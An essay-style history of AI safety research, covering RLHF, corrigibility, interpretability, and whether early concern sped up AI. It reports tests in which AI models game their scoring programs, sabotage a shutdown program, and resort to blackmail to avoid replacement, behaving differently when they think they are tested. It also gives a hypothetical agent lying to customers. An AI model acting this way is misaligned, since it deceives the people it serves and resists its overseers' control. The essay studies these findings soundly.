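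One way to make do with limited human feedback is to train a model to predict what a person would reward, and let the agent learn from the predictions. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) applied this method to Tetris. The agent learned quickly, clearing more than 50 lines a game on average by its third game, but the scores achievable with human feedback were low at that time. A program that evolved its strategy without a human teacher eventually cleared more than 580,000 lines a game, though it needed 3,000 games to get there.

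Neither project was meant to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did have that aim in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which cites Bostrom and Russell on the danger that an AI's objective will differ from what people want. They scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They also showed people pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better, instead of asking for ratings.

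A reward model then gives each clip a score, r, and a formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A is preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of comparisons in 1952, and chess ratings work in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the same formula to compare two answers from a chatbot.

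Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. Exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. If the person picks B, training moves the scores closer together or reverses their order. After training on thousands of choices, the model can score answers that nobody has looked at. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

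Researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human choices, which took less than an hour to make. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, and inverse reinforcement learning would not have helped because no person could have demonstrated one in that body. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 choices worked nearly as well as training with the true reward.

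The method could also teach agents the wrong behavior. In one test, a program stood in for the people and compared clips only from the start of training. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. OpenAI's announcement of the research described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

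OpenAI researchers first applied the method to language models in 2019. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to make OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 do what users asked (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

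The contractors preferred the new 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original, which was more than 100 times as large. In tasks where the models were supposed to rely on a given text, the trained models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original. They showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general.

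OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as now one stage of a longer process. Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as correct solutions in mathematics, and this training takes a growing share of their computing power. Human judgements remain important for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

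| Step | Early example | Did it need a large language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn comparisons into scores | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | No |
| Train a program on users' rewards | Isbell and colleagues, 2000 | No |
| Learn to predict a person's rewards | Knox and Stone, 2008 | No |
| Do this with deep neural networks | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No |
| Learn to answer almost any written request | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Yes |

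Everything above the last row could have come sooner. DeepMind had a deep network playing Atari games in 2013, so the experiments of 2017 could perhaps have been done three years earlier. But Cobot's model only added up weighted facts, such as how active a user had been, and more work in 2000 would not have enabled it to judge an essay. A team that perfected the method in 2005 would have waited more than ten years for a language model worth using it on.

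Even in 2017, work on RLHF may have been early. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defended his decision to work on the method. The objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models, so "you could have just waited". He had expected techniques such as breaking a hard question into easier ones to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the scale needed was off by a factor of about 100.

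Christiano also doubts that the method depended on him, because he thinks John Schulman, whose team he credits with ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. A critic in the same discussion replied that the only other company with such a system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. In fact, DeepMind also trained two language models with human feedback in 2022, but its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, so it had not discovered the method independently either. Commercial demand would probably have produced something similar within a few years of GPT-3. The safety researchers had a tested method ready when the models arrived, as people hope early work will, but their head start was about five years, not twenty.

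### What MIRI proved

MIRI spent most of the 2010s looking for a mathematical theory of how a highly capable AI should reason. It hoped such a theory would give much stronger guarantees than testing systems that people did not understand.

One target was corrigibility, meaning that an AI does not resist when people try to change it or switch it off. Yudkowsky had described the problem in 2001. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong simplified the problem to an AI with a single off button and asked what goal would make the AI not interfere with the button.

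If the AI expects 10 points for finishing its task and 2 points if someone presses the button, blocking the button is worth 8 points to it. One fix is to give the AI 8 extra points whenever someone presses the button, so that it gets 10 either way. Soares and his colleagues showed that an AI with this kind of bonus chooses its actions as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

This removes the AI's motive for blocking the button, but also any motive for keeping it working. If the wire corroded, the AI would not give up a hundredth of a point to repair it. If it built other programs to help with the task, it would have no reason to make sure that they also stopped when the button was pressed. Under one version of the bonus, the AI could gain by arranging for people to press the button after bad news. None of the proposals met all the requirements, and the problem remained open.

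Some related theory did apply to real learning programs. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari player, does not in the long run learn to avoid interruptions. The same year Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues combined the two ideas that had been separate since 2001. In their model, a robot does not know what a person wants and has to learn it from the person's actions. Christiano and colleagues described their own method as a special case of this model, but they didn't need the model to build their system, and most of their techniques came from earlier work on learning from preferences.

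Logical induction is the institute's most admired result. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, so it gives no guidance on what odds to put on a digit of π that nobody has calculated. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as the market prices of contracts that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement turns out to be true. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

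If the market kept charging 30 cents for contracts that pay $1 when a particular distant digit is 7, a trader could keep selling them. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would gain about 20 cents per contract on average. In a market that nobody can exploit, the price must therefore move towards 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices like this for all mathematical statements, and that it learns many patterns long before anyone proves them.

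The program is far too slow for any practical use. It shows that good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty is possible, which was not obvious before, but it does not make AI systems safer.

MIRI has become steadily more pessimistic about its own research. In 2016 it planned a second programme closer to machine learning, but did little of it because the main researchers left. In 2017 it began another, mostly in secret, and announced in 2020 that this had largely failed. By 2024 it had turned to policy and public communication because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. It also parted ways with its theoretical team.

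Other researchers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field for the research organisation FAR.AI. Nine thought the case for AI risk relied too much on certain kinds of theoretical argument, and four criticised research of this kind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said the theory-only projects of the past had not worked well. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, saying there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when it did much of this work. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so its side is under-represented.

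Hubinger's defence is good but incomplete. It explains why MIRI did not test large language models in 2014, but small learning programs already existed, and researchers could have tested whether those resisted interruption. Even so, MIRI's programme is the best available test of the argument from serial depth. The 2016 theorem needed no recent technology, so mathematicians could have started on it in 1995. If a complete theory of safe reasoning needs fifty years of successive steps, an extra twenty would have been very valuable. But the results so far give little sign that such a theory was near, or that developers would have built their systems to fit it. An earlier start would probably have produced more good theorems without making products safer.

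### Predictions that became experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and three colleagues, contained no proofs but had more influence on what researchers did next. It described five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase as a side effect of cleaning faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. People may not have time to check everything it does. It has to try new ways of cleaning without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and it should notice when a building differs from the ones where it learned.

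None of these problems was new. Weld and Etzioni had worked on side effects in 1994, and the bicycle that went in circles was a case of gaming a reward. But the list stated them in the language of machine learning, and a student could pick an item and start work. In Ord's terms, the list was mainly field-building and course setting.

The DeepMind paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented eight small grid worlds, each with a safety problem. In four of them, the reward the agent received did not account for the problem. In one of these, the agent might be interrupted on the way to its goal, but could press a button to disable the interruption. One of the two standard learning methods the researchers tested learned to press the button. Most of these worlds were simple enough that a good programmer could have built them in 1998, so an earlier start would have helped here.

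More capable models later made it possible to test the predictions in realistic settings. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, looked for reward gaming by OpenAI's o3 model. o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at difficult AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a larger set of mostly software tasks. The difference may be because o3 could see the scoring program in the first set. When asked to make a calculation faster, for example, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that. METR asked the model ten times whether the user had intended behaviour like this, and it answered no each time.

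Palisade Research, another nonprofit, tested resistance to shutdown the same year. It gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown program, for example by overwriting it. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100 runs.

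The model's resistance to shutdown resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, but conflicting instructions may explain it. Two DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, pointed out that the model had been told to allow shutdown but also to finish its problems. When they said plainly that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried many other wordings, and several newer models still interfered with shutdown under some of them. The results therefore support the prediction that an AI busy with a task may resist shutdown. They are weaker evidence for a general drive to survive, because a robot that reasoned as Omohundro described would not stop resisting just because its instructions were clearer.

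Bostrom's treacherous turn is harder to test, because it concerns an AI that behaves well when it thinks people are watching. Anthropic came close in a 2025 experiment in which its Claude Opus 4 model handled a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive was planning to replace it and having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 7% of those where it stated that it thought it was in a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour.

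OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, then tried to train such behaviour out. Across 26 tests, training o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception reduced its hidden rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and that accounted for part of the improvement. Bostrom had described this difficulty, and the experimenters knew to look for it because people had been discussing it for a decade.

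Some early predictions fared worse. Alex Turner, one of the researchers McLean interviewed, said that AI had not turned out to be a "literal genie" that misreads every request. A user can ask for a short program in a few careless words and usually get what they had in mind. This is evidence against the worry that ordinary human wishes would be very hard to convey, but not against Bostrom's paperclip maximiser scenario, in which the AI understands people but pursues a different goal.

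Turner also criticised a claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning would make an AI seize control of its own reward. He argued that reward changes how a system behaves but doesn't necessarily make the system want reward. Today's models partly support him. They do exploit the programs that score them, but few seem to care about reward in general, although the theory suggested they would.

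Other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. Omohundro's argument applied to "sufficiently advanced" systems, so when a model lets people switch it off, a defender can say that it was not advanced enough. Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy filled with tiny smiling faces has the same weakness. These ideas would have been more useful if the early writers had predicted what a system of modest ability would do, and how often, although they had no systems to test such predictions on.

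### Looking inside the network

Interpretability came only partly from safety research, as academics were working on it before safety became a common motive. In 2009, for example, Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues calculated which image would most strongly activate a chosen unit in a neural network.

An important recent method comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe photographs using only a few active elements at a time, and the elements came to resemble cells in the visual part of the brain. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere applied the same principle to language models by training a second network to break a model's activity down into thousands or millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match recognisable ideas. In 2024 Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge,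 and when researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

People worried about AI risk were responsible for much of the effort to work out how neural networks actually work. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, led this research at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, and named it mechanistic interpretability. Regulators and customers also wanted explanations, but much of the research that responded to them aimed to make users trust a system. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested some popular methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. When they scrambled the numbers the network had learned, some of the highlighted pictures hardly changed, so those pictures could not have shown what the network had learned.

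It is still unclear how much interpretability will contribute to safety. Six of the people McLean interviewed favoured it, more than any other research direction, but two were against it. Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception entirely. Ajeya Cotra wanted more people to test models from the outside. She thought this could provide up to 85% of what is needed, whereas interpretability, which people hoped would provide all of it, had made little progress. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on the method that splits a model's activity into features, after finding that a much simpler tool detected harmful requests better.

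An earlier start would have helped interpretability research most. When Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed account of one image network in 2020, the network was already six years old, and others could have analyzed it in 2015. The field lacked people, and ten more researchers could have learned by 2018 much of what was learned by 2022. Starting in 2005 would have been less useful, because the networks of the time were too small to contain much to find.

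### How much came from ordinary academic research

Much of this history involves people who were not thinking about extinction. If ordinary research would have produced most of the useful results anyway, the small size of the safety community in 2005 or 2015 mattered less than it seems.

In 2020 Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academia was contributing. He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and then asked what share of their work would help to make AGI safe:

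share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of work that makes AI more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps with the safety of present systems. S is the share that directly addresses the safety of present systems. SL is the part of all such safety work that will still help with AGI. Leech then assumed that a unit of this work was worth 80% less than a unit of work aimed at AGI. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as that of effective altruists and the organisations around them, though he had little confidence in the exact figures.

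An example with invented but moderate inputs shows why. If there are 90,000 academics, and C is 90%, CS is 1%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the share is 0.29%. That is the equivalent of 261 full-time researchers, or 52 after the 80% discount. At the time, 94 people had posted on the main online forum for alignment research since late 2018, and Leech knew of 37 who worked on alignment full-time.

Critics mostly objected to the size of the discount applied to academic work. One thought that research by people who are trying to do something else rarely helps with the hardest problems, and that the safety community did about 70% of the work by value. If that community had the equivalent of 37 people, the 261 academics who did the other 30% would count as about 16, which implies a discount of 94%. Another reader thought the loss could be anywhere from 10% to 98% when researchers don't have the real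 problem in mind. At 98%, the academics would count as about five people.

Other critics objected that most academic work advances AI's capabilities at least as much as its safety. One gave the example of formal methods, which prove that a program meets a specification but are no use until somebody can specify what "does not manipulate people" means. On the other hand, Leech left out research in companies, as well as the students and public influence that professors have.

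The history of human feedback supports both sides. Academics supplied the formula, the early experiments and most of the learning methods, while people concerned about safety combined them and persisted with language models. Interpretability followed a similar pattern. Discounting academic work by 80% to 95% seems reasonable, but even then academia's contribution was substantial because academia is so large. This history also suggests that a small safety group in 2005 would have gained more from following machine learning closely than from trying to invent everything itself.

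### An organisation that studied the AI of 2010

One participant in an online discussion of MIRI's record imagined a tiny organisation that tried, around 2010, to align larger versions of the best AI systems of the time. Much of its work would have been of no lasting use, because neural networks overtook most of those systems within a few years. But early practical results might have won it respect, money and talented recruits, who could then have moved to deep learning.

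An early start might also have failed badly. By 2015 a group committed to outdated methods could have made the whole subject look foolish, or been too set in its ways to change. If the subject had attracted a lot of money, established academics might have taken over its name for their existing research. The participant thought this had happened to Drexler when governments began to fund nanotechnology.

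Another participant suggested that such a group could have made datasets and public rankings, which often outlast the methods first tried on them. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was released in 2009, and neural networks won the contest based on it in 2012. A safety group could have collected examples of programs gaming their rewards, built small simulated worlds like DeepMind's seven years earlier, or recorded thousands of ordinary people's judgements about what a helpful assistant should do, all of which any learning system could have used.

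Such an organisation would probably have contributed more to today's methods than MIRI's theorems did, if it had stayed small and spent more time on problems than on the techniques then in use. In 2010, five people with ordinary computers could have made a good start on all three projects. The same group could have built the small worlds in 1995, but would have waited much longer for anyone to need them.

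## Whether early concern about AI sped up its development

People who worried about AI early may also have done harm, by drawing money and talent into the technology they feared. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have written this partly to tease Yudkowsky, a harsh critic. But if early concern brought AGI much closer, starting ten years sooner with ten times as many people might have made things worse.

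### How DeepMind found its first money

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to start a company to build AGI, but few investors were interested in any kind of AI. That August, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute and funded by the investor Peter Thiel. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he needed a minute with Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. millicosm's *Book Review* relays a similar account from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, in which Legg was the link to Yudkowsky. Thiel provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

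The introduction is well documented, but fear of AI explains little of what followed. In 2009 Thiel said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long. According to *Book review*, another discussion of Mallaby's history, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because so few people agreed with it, and by late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Hassabis had wanted since 1997 to build a program that could beat the best human Go player. He and his co-founders worried about AGI but concluded that their worry made them the right people to build it.

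Without Thiel, Hassabis might have lost a year or two, or paid for a smaller company by making games, but he probably would not have waited much longer. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students published their image recognition results, and four companies bid to hire all three. Metz and colleagues describe how the price rose from Baidu's first offer of $12 million to $44 million, about twenty times Thiel's investment in DeepMind. By the end of that year Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind too. People who worried about AI risk played no part in Hinton's breakthrough, which would have brought money into the field even without DeepMind.

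DeepMind also contributed less to today's language models than one might expect from its fame, because it underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. It may have affected the pace of AI more by alarming Elon Musk than through its work on those models.

### A rival to Google

Musk met Hassabis around 2012 and told him he planned to colonise Mars, partly to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. He lost what influence he had when Google bought the company in 2014. By the following summer he had read *Superintelligence*, attended the Puerto Rico conference and quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether machines should be allowed to replace humans. A few weeks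 later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI at the end of 2015.

The plan for a competitor to Google predated the quarrel. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This email, which became public during Musk's later lawsuit, is the clearest evidence that worry about AI created a new competitor.

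If Altman and Musk had not worried, Google would probably have kept Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, who left the company to help found OpenAI. For several years that would have made little difference to the pace of AI. In an excerpt from *AI Valley* published by Big Think, Gary Rivlin describes Google as still the undisputed leader after OpenAI's founding. Musk complained to Altman that OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind, and the money Musk had promised was in doubt. Musk left in 2018, and OpenAI survived by raising $1 billion from Microsoft the next year. If it had closed instead, hardly anyone would now accuse its founders of speeding up AGI, because that accusation depends on its language models.

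### The push for larger language models

OpenAI's first language models grew out of Alec Radford's experiments with predicting text, which had little to do with safety. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then led the effort to make them much bigger. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom the blogger henryaj quotes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 advanced chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train one model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei insisted, and OpenAI released the result, GPT-3, in 2020. He believed that being ahead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before anyone deployed them.

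In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and seven colleagues also published measurements of what scale achieves. They found that a language model's error in predicting text, L, falls in a regular way as its developers use more computing power, C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts the error by 11%, to 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, times its earlier size. A thousand times as much cuts it by 29%. These gains are small but predictable, so a company can train several small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a $10 million model will predict text before paying for it. The line does not show which new abilities the model will have. Four of the ten researchers later co-founded Anthropic.

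Other companies were already moving in the same direction. Researchers at Baidu had published similar scaling laws in December 2017, and they were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Google released a language model with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft had built one with 17 billion by February 2020. Both companies could learn from OpenAI's GPT-2, so their models are not fully independent evidence. GPT-3 was also much larger, with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as its nearest rival.

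People with money were less eager. Bill Gates told Altman that he doubted large language models could work, and he stayed sceptical until August 2022, when GPT-4 answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test. Google had by then trained a model three times the size of GPT-3, but it didn't offer the public a comparable chatbot until it had to hurry to compete with ChatGPT. Without Amodei's group, something like ChatGPT might have arrived one to three years later. That is only a guess, but a ten-year delay is hard to believe because Google already had most of what it needed to build one.

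henryaj also blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Amodei and Paul Christiano helped to invent, and writes that without it language models merely parrot their training text. This overstates its importance. In 2021 Google researchers taught a model to follow many kinds of instructions using written examples alone. Human feedback made chatbots better and easier to sell, and probably brought them forward by months rather than years.

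### A company founded to be safer

Amodei disliked OpenAI's deal with Microsoft because he thought it made the company too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, which they meant to run with much tighter controls. Its first investors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose fund had owned about 1% of DeepMind, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants.

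Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders can raise money without him, and that people will need his donations most if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his investments will do best. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

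Tallinn is probably right about the money, since by 2021 ordinary investors would have backed a team that had worked on GPT-3. But a reputation for safety also attracts staff, and he accepts that investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped early recruiting. That reputation still attracts people such as Carlsmith, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later left it for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Such a move can make Claude safer and also make the company more successful.

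Anthropic's effect on the speed of AI development is unclear. It was privately testing a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it showed real restraint by choosing not to release Claude to the public first. By 2023, though, it was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead to catch. If nobody had founded Anthropic, most of its researchers would have gone on improving models at OpenAI or elsewhere, and the main difference would have been that OpenAI had one fewer strong competitor.

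### The case for net harm

In an essay, henryaj describes these events as a partly self-fulfilling prophecy. People who feared powerful AI made chatbots usable, and their scaling laws made huge training runs a safer investment. It was not obvious that anybody else wanted to spend millions of dollars on language models. The people who did often gave the excuse that they had to stay ahead of China, but a Chinese laboratory has since released an open model nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the price. Leo Szilard tried secrecy before he helped to build the atomic bomb, and henryaj suggests that the people who feared AI should have begun with secrecy too, while conceding that all this might have happened anyway.

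The comparison with Szilard is partly fair. Kaplan and his colleagues published a finding that rivals could use to decide where to invest, and Szilard would have tried to stop them. But secrecy would have achieved less in 2020 than in 1940. Google had already published the transformer, and Baidu its scaling results, so OpenAI could have kept secret only how well the method worked at a larger size. That might have delayed rivals by a year or so, but OpenAI would also have had to give up selling access to the model.

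"Someone else would have done it" is a better excuse for a single researcher, such as Hinton, than for a group. Amodei's circle supplied the leader, much of the evidence and many of the engineers, and nobody could have replaced all of them quickly. Some people who defend working at AI companies make a stronger argument. They say that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main effect will be to leave the work to people who care less about the danger, not to slow it down. That argument depends on whether worried founders and employees make a company behave differently.

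When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they demanded that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money than Google did but refused these conditions, so they chose Google. Hodson reports that a formal contract gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. The founders were clearly sincere, but the protections proved weak. Google later rejected DeepMind's request for more independence, and in 2025 it dropped its own promise not to use AI for weapons.

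OpenAI's record is similar. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman because, according to Metz and colleagues, the members who opposed him no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors and employees pressed for his return, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him.

Anthropic had more influence on its rivals. In September 2023 it published a policy in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published similar ones. Critics reply that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it becomes expensive. They also point out that in 2024 Anthropic opposed the parts of a California bill that would have let the state act before any harm occurred.

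In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and DeepMind a C−, while Meta and Musk's xAI each got a D. The three companies with the closest ties to the early safety community got the highest grades, but none did well. The institute belongs to the same community, so it may value the things these companies are good at. Musk had feared AI for longer than most founders, so a founder's worry is clearly not enough to earn a company a good grade.

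The last reply is that without early concern, few people would now be working on safety. *The AI people have been right a lot* cites Chris Olah, whose early openness to the idea that AI would matter enormously led him to work on interpretability and help found Anthropic. The history of human feedback suggests that academics would have produced some of the same techniques anyway, but they might not have thought to test whether a model behaves well only while people are watching.

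### A history in which nobody worried

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, wrote an imagined history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton and Russell never worry about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Neural networks still win the image recognition contest in 2012, and the transformer still comes out of work on machine translation. But companies treat language models as dull office software, and cloud providers sell early versions without safeguards.

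By 2025 these systems are causing small disasters. A telephone company rewards its customer service program for closing complaints quickly, and the program learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. Managers add monitoring screens and keep using it. Around the same time, companies discover the benefits of scale, and because computing power is already plentiful and cheap, they catch up in about three years instead of the roughly eight it took in reality. By 2028 AI runs much of the economy. Almost nobody has studied how it might go wrong, and by the time safety seems urgent, it is probably too late.

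Manheim says the story is not evidence. He is criticizing the assumption that if no one had worried about AI early on, it would have arrived slowly and left people more time to make it safe. He considers that assumption just as fictional as the story.

The fast ending depends on computing power becoming much cheaper while nobody is using it for language models. In the story, a model as large as GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026, compared with $100 million or more for the real one in 2023. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, roughly its recent rate, a $100 million model would still cost about $44 million three years later. Better training methods could account for the rest, but researchers found many of those methods by working on large language models, which few people in the story are doing. Manheim also has the Dutch company ASML license its chipmaking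 technology to other firms, which makes chips plentiful for reasons unrelated to worries about AI. A more gradual catch-up is at least as likely as the fast one.

One reader thought that even this alternative history differed too much from the real one. The reader argued that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind, with less attention to the danger. The idea of thinking machines was already widespread. Philosophy students read about the Turing test, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had published dates for human-level machines. The reader thought that somebody would have tried to build better chatbots as soon as neural networks allowed it, and that Yudkowsky's introductions only sped up deals others would have made.

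Manheim answered that people who argue this way treat the course of technology as fixed. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, given their aims at the time, would have focused on language models. He cited solar and nuclear power as technologies that people neglected for decades after the excitement faded. Nuclear power is the better example, because many countries stopped building reactors they knew how to build, while governments kept funding solar power. But reactors were expensive and unpopular, whereas any large technology company could try a language model for a small part of its budget.

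Both sides accept some delay and expect less work on safety. They disagree about how much the founders' beliefs shaped what companies built, and Manheim has a good point about safety. Competition gives companies a reason to make models more capable, whatever their founders believe. It also gives them a reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but not to look for faults that will matter only when the models are much more powerful.

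### Three quantities that decide the answer

Whether early concern about AI did net harm depends mainly on how many years it brought AGI forward (a), what fraction of safety progress requires capable models (f), and how much better developers behave because of that concern (c).

Suppose early concern made capable models and AGI both arrive a years sooner. Researchers then lose a years of the work that does not need capable models, such as theory and building institutions. They lose none of the work that does, because they have the models for just as long before AGI comes. If losing a full year of all safety work adds r percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and better conduct removes c points, then

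change in risk = r × a × (1 − f) − c

The numbers below are invented, with r set at 2.

| Case | Years sooner (a) | Share needing capable models (f) | Benefit of better conduct (c) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 25% | 3 points | +3 points |
| Less acceleration | 1 | 25% | 3 points | −1.5 points |
| More work needs models | 4 | 75% | 3 points | −1 point |
| Conduct improves more | 4 | 25% | 7 points | −1 point |

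Early concern did harm in the starting case, but changing any one of the three quantities would make it beneficial, and none of the changes is absurd.

The history gives some guidance on a and f. An acceleration of one to three years fits the evidence on language models better than zero or ten. Much of the technical safety work that companies use today needed capable models, but laws and international agreements take years to negotiate whether or not such models exist. If a is two years and f is 60%, the loss is 1.6 points. Nobody knows whether c, the benefit from better conduct, exceeds that loss, and it could even be negative if an extra competitor pushes every company to take more risks.

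The formula also leaves out the researchers whom early concern brought into the field, which makes early concern look worse than it was. It also holds the time between capable models and AGI constant. If Manheim is right that a later start would have shortened that time, starting early gave people longer to study the models. Someone who expects alignment to come mostly from experiments should value that extra time highly, but someone who thinks it needs a theory first, as MIRI did, would have preferred a later start.

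### Which kinds of early work carried the danger

Most of the risk that early concern would speed up AI development came from publicity about the power of AGI. Hearing that AGI is possible, and that whoever builds it first may shape the future, can lead one person to prepare for it and another to build it. It led Musk to do both. Introducing founders to investors was even riskier, because it turned that idea directly into a company.

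Research that makes a model more useful, such as training on human feedback, carries a moderate risk of speeding up AI development, since companies can sell the result. Papers on reward design carry less risk. The 1999 theorem on shaping can help an agent learn faster, but it interested specialists and did not lead anyone to found a company. Logical induction has probably not sped up any product. The risk from tests of dangerous abilities is harder to judge, because a result that alarms regulators can also impress investors.

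The effect of early concern also depends on its timing. By a rough calculation, the fastest computer in the world in 1995 would have needed more than a century to train GPT-2, so even great excitement about AI that year could not have produced a useful language model. In 2015 a few rich people could fund real progress, and some did. Five researchers collecting examples of reward gaming in 2005 would have run little risk of speeding up AGI, but a campaign in 2012 to convince investors of AGI's power might have sped it up a good deal.

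## What the history implies for work now

It would have been sensible for a few researchers to study AI risk in 1995 or 2005, even though AGI then seemed decades away. Some people argue that, by the same reasoning, expecting AGI around 2050 is no excuse for doing nothing now.

### 2055 as a date to plan for

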